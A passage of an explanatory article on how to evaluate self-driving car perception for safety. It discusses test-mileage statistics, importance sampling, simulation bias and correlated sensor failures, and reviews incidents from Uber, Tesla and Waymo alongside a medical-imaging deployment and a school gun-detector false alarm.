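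Testing for less severe events takes much less driving. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough. But Kalra and Paddock call this a theoretical lower bound, because a real fleet will injure some people during testing. Measuring the injury rate to within 20% would take about 125 million miles. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

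A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and 275 million would take a little over five months. Robotaxi companies already publish crash rates for their own fleets, but this evidence arrives only after the cars are on public roads. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the 8.8 billion miles.

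Retraining also poses a problem, because a company that replaces its detector every few months technically has a new system each time and has to argue that the miles driven with the old one still count. A fixed test set is better in this respect, since engineers can rerun it on every version overnight and see whether an old fault has come back.

### Collecting hard cases

A test set can consist of deliberately chosen scenes instead of a random sample of driving. A company can search its fleet's recordings for moments when the driver braked hard or two sensors disagreed, and pay people to label those instead of hours of empty motorway. CODA and other collections of unusual objects apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

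A fixed test set can provide evidence about rare failures if its makers knew which situation to collect and how often it occurs. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and a company has 3,000 independent recordings of this happening. If its detector detects the child in every one, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 such events, or one in a million hours of driving. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take three million hours without such a failure.

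It is hard to know what to collect. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that near misses a car handled well are as informative as crashes, so collecting crashes alone is not enough. Much of the recording before a crash may also contain nothing critical. A search can easily overlook failures that had no consequences. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, nobody brakes and nothing flags the recording to be saved.

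The Good–Turing formula estimates how much a collection of hard cases leaves out. The chance that the next hard case will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases collected. If 150 of the 3,000 cases were the only one of their kind, about one future case in 20 would be of a kind the test set doesn't cover. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate depends on how finely one divides the cases into kinds.

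Hard cases are also useful for training. Liu and Feng argue that rarity makes it difficult for a neural network to learn from dangerous events even when its training data include them. During training, each example nudges the network's settings in some direction. Suppose that ordinary scenes contribute nothing useful on average, only random nudges, and that a fraction $\rho_B$ of the data is safety-critical. If the nudges from both kinds of scene are similar in size, then

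$$\sigma^2_{\text{all data}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho_B}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical data only}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimated direction of improvement. With one critical example in a million, the network would need about a million times as much data to get an equally clear signal. Liu and Feng note that most research on unbalanced image data deals with ratios of about 100 to one.

A company can't use the same recordings both to retrain a detector and to estimate how often it fails. After engineers have retrained the detector on its failures, a perfect score on those recordings shows that it has learned them, and the rule of three no longer applies.

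### Making danger more common

Testers can create dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million. A simulator could make this happen on half of all trips, so each simulated cut-in would count as $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two millionths, of a real one. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 500 cut-ins, and 100 of those end in a crash, the estimated rate of such crashes is 100 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in five million trips.

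In general, if traffic produces a situation $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the test produces it with probability $q(x)$,

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The method is hard to use on long drives because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at every step. If the weight at each of 100 steps is off by a factor of 1.1, the product is off by a factor of nearly 14,000. A few drives with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests had covered only short scenes with few road users.

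In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept most of the weights at 1. In their simulator, every vehicle behaves as in recorded traffic except at selected moments, when one nearby vehicle may make a dangerous move. A neural network learns how likely this move should be. The team trained it only on moments when a crash could happen soon, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

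In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests with natural traffic and about once in 310 with the altered traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. With the altered traffic, the team needed 91,000 tests to measure the rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million with natural traffic. They then put a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. On these tracks, 156 and 117 tests were enough, instead of 25 million and 21 million.

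These reductions are very large, and they mostly answer Kalra and Paddock's objection when the aim is to test how a car responds to other drivers. They help less with testing a detector, because the simulator varied how other vehicles moved on different road layouts but left out weather. A detector that misses people carrying umbrellas would do as well in these tests as one that doesn't.

The method also requires a test that can produce every situation that could cause a crash. If the designers leave one out, it has zero probability in the test, however often it happens on the road, and the estimated crash rate is too low on average. The result doesn't show this error, because its margin of error covers only the situations that the simulator can produce.

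Researchers have also tried sampling detection errors more often. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) treats the perception system's output as the only source of randomness, so the probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of each output given the current state. This lets testers look for the runs of errors that lead to a crash. But they need a model of how often the detector makes each error, which they have to build from recordings. If a detector misses the same pedestrian for 16 seconds once in 10,000 hours, a model built from six hours of data won't include it.

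The methods are still improving. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) adapt the sampling to the system's state. They estimated failure rates more accurately than earlier techniques did on four test systems.

### Simulated hours

Simulation can supply the nine million hours without anyone getting hurt. A thousand computers, each simulating one car at real speed, would take about a year. But the estimate has two sources of error, and longer runs reduce only one of them:

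$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term comes from chance and shrinks as the number of runs $n$ grows. The bias $b$ comes from differences between the simulator and the world, and it stays the same however many runs there are. Philion and colleagues wrote in 2020 that driving simulators could give only biased estimates of real-world performance. If a simulator makes pedestrians ten times easier to find than they are, a billion runs will give a very precise estimate of the miss rate, but it will be too low.

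A simulation can also test a detector on the same pedestrians repeatedly. If the simulator draws its pedestrians from 200 digital models, running it longer adds new positions and lighting but no new clothes or wheelchairs.

### Two sensors and a shared cause

The remaining reply is that no single detector has to be nearly perfect if the car has several. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. Testers can check each system's miss rate with a few thousand encounters, so redundancy seems to let them verify a combined rate that is too low to test directly.

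Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each system's misses has a cause that affects both at once. If $p$ is the miss rate of each system, the rate at which both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2$$

If $\beta$ is 1%, shared causes contribute 10 per million and coincidence adds 0.98 per million, which makes about 11 per million.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two systems both miss | Three systems all miss |
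|---|---|---|
| None | 1 per million | 0.001 per million |
| 0.1% | 2 per million | 1 per million |
| 1% | 11 per million | 10 per million |
| 10% | 101 per million | 100 per million |

The right-hand column assumes that a shared cause disables all three systems. Adding radar makes a joint miss 1,000 times rarer if the systems fail independently, but if 1% of misses have a shared cause, it lowers the rate only from 11 per million to 10.

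Misses can coincide even when no single fault affects both systems. Suppose heavy rain falls 1% of the time, and each system misses 5% of pedestrians in heavy rain but only 0.05% in dry weather. Each system's overall miss rate is still about one in 1,000. If the misses are independent within each weather condition, the rate at which both systems miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005², or about 25 per million, and most of these joint misses happen in the rain.

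Mobileye, which supplies carmakers, made an early case for redundancy in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It calculated that testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. To avoid this, it assumed that sensors are approximately independent, meaning that they fail together at no more than some fixed multiple of the rate expected by chance. It conceded that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argued that the two tend to make different mistakes in these conditions, with cameras missing objects and lidar reporting objects that aren't there.

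The weak point is the assumption that common causes raise the joint failure rate by a fixed multiple. Two independent systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours. If 1% of their failures have a common cause, they would fail together about once in three million hours, over 300 times as often. For two systems that each miss one event in 1,000, the same 1% raises the joint rate only 11-fold. The multiple grows as the sensors get better because halving each system's failure rate cuts coincidental joint failures to a quarter, but those with a common cause only to a half.

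Recent work gives several reasons to expect sensors to fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, finds the assumption that sensors fail independently reasonable for simple cases, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, and it can also fail when bad conditions outside coincide with a worn or slightly displaced sensor. The resulting errors can look like ordinary clutter, so the software may accept them as real objects. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors with different physical principles reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them.

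Neural networks may themselves add a common cause of failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of separate networks were correlated, so engineers can't assume the errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The experiments did not compare cameras with lidar or radar, which differ more than the sources tested, so errors across those sensors could be less correlated.

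How a car combines its sensors also matters. Many detectors feed camera and lidar data into one network, and tests on damaged data suggest that such networks depend mostly on the lidar. The figures for two independent systems don't apply to them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that overlapping fields of view provide redundancy but not independence, and proposes separate sensing channels, each able to drive the car without the other. This removes some shared causes of failure, though rain can still affect both channels. But a car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle will also brake for false detections from both.

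Fixed test sets are useful for checking the assumption that two detectors fail independently. An engineer can run a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same labelled scenes and count the pedestrians that both miss. If each misses 10% and both miss 5%, they fail together five times as often as chance would predict. Most of the pedestrians missed by both will be distant or half hidden, so the multiple may differ for the rare misses that matter most. Measuring the multiple for those rare misses takes more data, but less than proving the system safe. If the true joint rate is 11 per million, about 270,000 independent encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million encounters without a joint miss.

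## What went wrong in deployed perception systems

Automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and investigators have described some of their failures in enough detail to show which part of the system was at fault. In some cases the system didn't detect what was in front of it. In others it detected the objects but misjudged what they would do or how the car should respond. A detection benchmark can reveal the first kind of fault if its test data include similar conditions, but it mostly can't reveal the second, because it scores only how well the system detects objects.

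### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, spent 20 months on the case. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that the car had radar, lidar and a camera. A human operator sat behind the wheel.

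The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and followed her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Her label kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". *Blind Spot*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking. Without her earlier positions, the tracker couldn't estimate her speed, so the software had no indication that she was walking towards the car's lane.

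| Time before impact | Distance at 40 mph | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | detected her for the first time |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | planned to steer around her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | alerted the operator that it was slowing gradually |

The software wasn't designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Smart Cities Dive, so even a steady "pedestrian" label might not have led it to predict Herzberg's path. Uber's developers had also switched off emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. A car travelling at 40 mph needs 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Full braking from 21 metres, if it had taken effect instantly, would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to about 10 mph.

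Average precision penalises wrong labels. Each frame in which the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle would count as a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle detection, so a test set with many people pushing bicycles could have exposed the confusion. But average precision scores each frame separately, so it would have given the same penalty to a detector that classified her as a bicycle throughout. That detector would have kept her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving into the road.

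Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. At 40 mph, the car would then have been over 70 metres away, about three times the stopping distance. This is the company's own account of how new software handles a crash its engineers had already studied, but it suggests that the sensor data were good enough to detect her in time.

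The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was watching a video on a phone, and criticised Uber's safety culture. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Tests of the software alone would not have covered the operator's behaviour or the way the unit managed safety.

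### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then the case covered about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

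Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

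A detection benchmark would have been most useful in this case. Tests in bad weather can measure how many more vehicles a detector misses than in clear weather, while scores on clear-weather images alone would have revealed little. But even the bad-weather tests would not have measured how the system responds after the detector misses a vehicle. If glare hides a car ahead, the benchmark counts one missed object, whether the system warns its driver in time or continues as if the road were empty.

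NHTSA has asked Tesla for something close to benchmark results. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, told Tesla to supply the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the true and false positives and negatives of the software that recognises poor visibility, and for the numbers of foggy, dusty and glaring scenes in the training and test data. The agency evidently considers component scores relevant to safety, provided they are broken down by condition.

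In the letter, the agency also asks about matters that such scores leave out. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why. It also asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective, and a crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes alone. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data could have hidden other crashes, and it has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode. Tesla's own assessment is that an update to the visibility software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

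### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo gave the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car then drove past to clear the road.

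The fault was therefore in prediction and planning. The cars had detected the buses, and recognising them as priority vehicles helped trigger the mistake. The release that introduced the fault could have had the same detection scores as the one before it. nuScenes has a class for buses, but its detection task does not cover flashing lights or stop arms.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But in one incident documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

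Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the updated vehicles handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public can't see how many there were. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

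At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin one morning that January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

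In this incident, the software responded correctly until a human assistant overruled it. Even an evaluation of the detector, tracker and planner would have left out the assistant, who was also part of the system. The incident also shows why counting violations can't establish whether the November fix worked, since engineers may have completely removed one cause while others remained.

### Poles, floods and closed lanes

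In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled 672 cars. According to its recall report to NHTSA, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, an estimate of how bad it would be to hit it. The map also lacked the alley's hard edge. The car had therefore registered the pole, but its planner gave little weight to avoiding it. nuScenes doesn't score detectors on poles, so this car could have had a perfect NDS whether or not it detected them.

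A similar recall in May 2026 involved Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The failures in closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception failure in a broad sense and the second is a planning failure, but Waymo doesn't say how many of the incidents involved each.

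A perception system can detect the objects in a construction zone without recognising the zone itself. Traffic cones are one of the ten classes in nuScenes, and a detector could draw a tight box around every cone in a row without indicating that the row closes a lane. Developers have to write or train another part of the system to identify the closure, and detection scores don't measure whether that part works.

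By 29 June, Waymo had updated its cars to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and drive slower where one seemed likely. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November but had not yet finished a remedy.

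As with the school buses, a fix based on known incidents had not prevented new ones. Engineers can replay the 13 spring incidents on new software and confirm that it handles them all, but the next closure may have a different arrangement of cones, signs and lorries.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car apparently needed to store the signal, as it would store a road sign until it had passed it. Hand signals are harder to handle this way because the officer can change them at any moment.

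A detection benchmark can barely reveal this fault. nuScenes places police officers in the same class as all other pedestrians. It also leaves an object out of the scoring if no lidar or radar point falls on it, so a detector isn't penalized for missing an officer hidden behind a lorry. This rule is reasonable for judging a detector, which can't draw a box around something no sensor can reach, but the car still has to keep track of the hidden officer.

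In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan argues that robotaxis cope well with ordinary conditions but struggle with the social side of driving. A driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock can guess that the officer doesn't want anyone to overtake. Hogan's interpretation fits the closed lanes and hand signals, but he is a journalist and, like everyone outside the company, can't see the software's logs.

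### An eye clinic and a school

The same gap between test scores and performance in use appears in medicine. Google developed software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It grades whole images and does not draw boxes around objects. In earlier tests, it correctly identified more than 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity, or recall) and more than 90% of healthy eyes (its specificity). Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

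In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results. The rejections were a safety measure, since a patient with an unusable image had to see a specialist. But some patients then had to travel to another clinic on another day for an eye that might be healthy.

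Accuracy on usable images doesn't count the images the software rejects. If the software finds 90% of the diseased eyes it grades, and rejects healthy and diseased eyes equally often, it identifies 0.79 × 0.90, or 71%, of all diseased eyes. Detecting the rest depends on whether the patient reaches a specialist.

The software's accuracy carried over to Thai patients, however. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested it prospectively on 7,651 people in the national screening programme. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and the two were about equally good at clearing healthy patients. The earlier tests had predicted fairly well how accurately the software would read images, but not how often the images would be good enough for it to read.

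On 20 October 2025, a gun detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm. The district's security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old. Omnilert, which supplies the system, said the process had worked as intended because its purpose was to get a person to check the image quickly.

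A precision score is a poor guide to how often such alarms will occur, because precision depends on how common guns are in the test data. Suppose a detector finds 95% of guns and raises a false alarm on one gun-free image in 1,000. If half the test images contain a gun, its precision is 99.9%. In a school where one image in ten million contains a gun, only about one alarm in 10,500 would be real. These figures are invented, and a real system can filter its alarms over several images, but nearly every alarm from a sensitive detector in an ordinary school will still be false. The response to an alarm matters at least as much as a few points of average precision.

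### Incidents as evidence

Only two of these nine cases, Tesla's crashes and the bag of crisps, were mainly failures of detection. The other seven were the Uber crash, Waymo's problems with a pole, school buses, floods, closed lanes and hand signals, and the Thai clinics. These cases don't give a reliable estimate of the share of all failures that detection errors cause. Even if the nine were a random sample, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 3% to 60%.

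The recorded incidents are a biased sample. An incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. Cameras on Austin's school buses film passing cars, but a missed detection that harms nobody usually leads to no complaint or police report. Waymo wrote the explanations in its own recall reports and knows more than anyone else about which part failed. Most of the cases also come from a company that uses several kinds of sensor and has tested for years. Its engineers have probably fixed most of the common detection errors already, so the remaining faults would tend to be unusual. A company at an earlier stage might have very different faults.

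A collision doesn't prove that any part of the software was at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also estimated, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that account is right, no detector relying on the same sensors could have done much better, although a more cautious planner might have passed the parked cars more slowly.

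The incidents show that a system can detect the relevant objects and still behave dangerously. One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that good detection guarantees safety, but defenders of leaderboards rarely claim this. The school-bus recall doesn't contradict their weaker claim that better detection helps safety, since a car that couldn't detect buses at all would have done worse.

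Incident counts also need to be compared with miles driven. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations came within 50 days, or about 14 million miles at that rate, so police cited a car roughly once every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was certainly higher. Driving 1.2 million miles at 30 mph takes 40,000 hours, which helps explain how such a fault could get through testing.

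### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's fleet has a much better overall record than a list of recalls suggests. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) covers the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

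The main difficulty is deciding what "comparable" means. In a paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police crash records and mileage from the same areas, and adjusted for where within each city the robotaxis drive. They also increased the number of human injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that, by an official estimate, are not reported to the police.

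Critics of this kind of comparison object that Waymo chose the method and is judging its own product. They add that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The estimate of unreported crashes is also uncertain, and the cars have driven mostly in cities with mild weather.

Removing the allowance for unreported crashes would lower the human crash rate by 32% and reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. If a careful driver in a new car had half as many injury crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's advantage over that driver would be 64%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage.

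Chance can't explain the 82% reduction either. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 208 people in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37, and random variation in that number would change the reduction only to somewhere between about 76% and 88%. The rate is probably higher on city streets, which would make the estimate more precise.

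Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Injury claims were 92% lower for the driverless cars, and property damage claims were 88% lower. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent, but it supports the same conclusion with different data.

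The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is strong, but the evidence about deaths is still limited. At the national rate of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles. With so few expected, one or two more or fewer would completely change the comparison.

Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that even a lower overall crash rate doesn't excuse negligent driving or putting more risk on vulnerable people. For example, none of the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so they don't count toward the company's crash rate. A fleet could reduce injuries by 82% and still endanger children getting off a bus more often than human drivers do. Checking this would require comparing how often the fleet and human drivers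 pass stopped buses, and Waymo's safety board did review human rates before it decided on the recall.

The crash record is good evidence about the whole system, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the detector. Waymo's cars have no driver who could be drunk or distracted, and they combine several kinds of sensor with detailed maps, cautious planning and remote assistance. Neither Waymo nor its main competitors have published leaderboard scores for the perception software in their robotaxis, so outsiders can't check whether the fleets with more accurate detectors have fewer crashes.

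## What an evaluation aimed at safety would measure

To decide whether a detector is good enough for a particular car, engineers can start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work out what the detector has to do to prevent it. This gives them a numerical requirement they can test. Average precision doesn't provide such a requirement, because engineers can't calculate from a car's speed and brakes whether an mAP of 0.6 is enough.

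### From a hazard to a distance

Rearranging the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues gives the distance that a car at speed $v$ needs to stop, where $t$ is the delay between the software registering a pedestrian and the car braking, and $a$ is the braking rate:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, the car covers 7 metres before it brakes. It needs another 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², as on a dry road, or 24 metres at 4 m/s², as on a wet one.

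| Speed | Distance needed, braking at 6 m/s² | Distance needed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 31 m |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 57 m |

To stop in time at 50 km/h, a car has to be tracking a pedestrian reliably before it gets within 23 metres on a dry road or 31 metres on a wet one. Rain adds 8 metres to the distance and makes pedestrians harder to detect, so a clear-weather score makes the car look safer than it is in rain.

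Tracking usually takes more than one detection. Suppose the tracker needs four in a row, as in Schreier and colleagues' simulated car, and the sensor scans ten times a second. If the pedestrian first comes into view 49 metres ahead, the sensor completes 13 scans before the car reaches the 31-metre mark. A detector that finds the pedestrian in 90% of scans, independently each time, would not detect the pedestrian four times in a row on about 1.2% of approaches. At 98%, it would fail on about one in 12,000. Real misses tend to come in runs, so engineers have to measure the failure rate on recordings of whole approaches instead of calculating it from single scans.

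Evaluators also have to decide how reliable the detector must be. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 hours, and its makers accept one late detection in a million hours, the detector may be late in one encounter out of 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this limit takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a late detection.

### What to record

Because a car needs distance to stop, a safety evaluation could score encounters with pedestrians instead of frames. For each pedestrian the car approaches, evaluators would record the distance at which the track became stable and the longest gap in detection after that. A gap matters if it is longer than the tracker can bridge.

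An evaluation aimed at safety would also report results separately for each condition, and give the worst result alongside the average. Suppose 2% of encounters happen on dark, rainy nights, and the detector is late in 10% of those but in only 0.1% of the others. Two thirds of all late detections then happen on those nights, even though the average rate of 0.3% looks acceptable. The evaluation would also report results separately for different groups of people, particularly children, whom detectors miss more often than adults.

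The same evaluation should include delay, because the vehicle keeps moving while the detector processes an image. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres in every extra tenth of a second. A detector that takes 0.2 seconds longer than another has to detect pedestrians from about 3 metres farther away to be equally useful, so engineers can compare a slow, accurate detector with a fast, less accurate one in metres.

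A detector could meet all these requirements by reporting pedestrians everywhere, so the evaluation also has to count the false detections per hour of driving that would make the car brake. Sudden braking endangers the people behind. If two cars travel at 50 km/h and can brake equally hard, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less.

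Confidence scores need a test of their own because the planner acts on them. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are real objects. The usual measure sorts the boxes into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its precision:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

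Here $n_b$ is the number of boxes in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If 600 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 but a precision of 0.8, and 400 have an average confidence of 0.5 and a precision of 0.45, the error is 0.08. The error should be low in each condition, since a detector could be well calibrated by day and overconfident at night.

### Knowing when it can't see

No detector works in every fog. A car can still be safe if it recognises how far it can see and slows down accordingly. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the fastest speed at which a car can stop within a distance $d$:

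$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right)$$

On a wet road with a half-second delay, a car that can reliably detect pedestrians only 25 metres ahead should go no faster than 44 km/h. At 15 metres, the limit is 33 km/h. Evaluators can therefore compare a system's estimate of its detection range with its actual range. Overestimating the range is dangerous, and underestimating it makes the car needlessly slow.

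A driver-assistance system also has to warn the driver in time. The US road safety agency's letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility comes close to a test plan for this. In it, NHTSA (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise the problem after fog or something else that obscures the view first appears, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how much time passes between the warning and the system switching itself off. NHTSA also asks which poor-visibility conditions the system can't recognise at all. If the system takes two seconds to recognise fog and another second to warn the driver, a car at 70 km/h travels 58 metres before the warning.

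### Requirements from human eyesight

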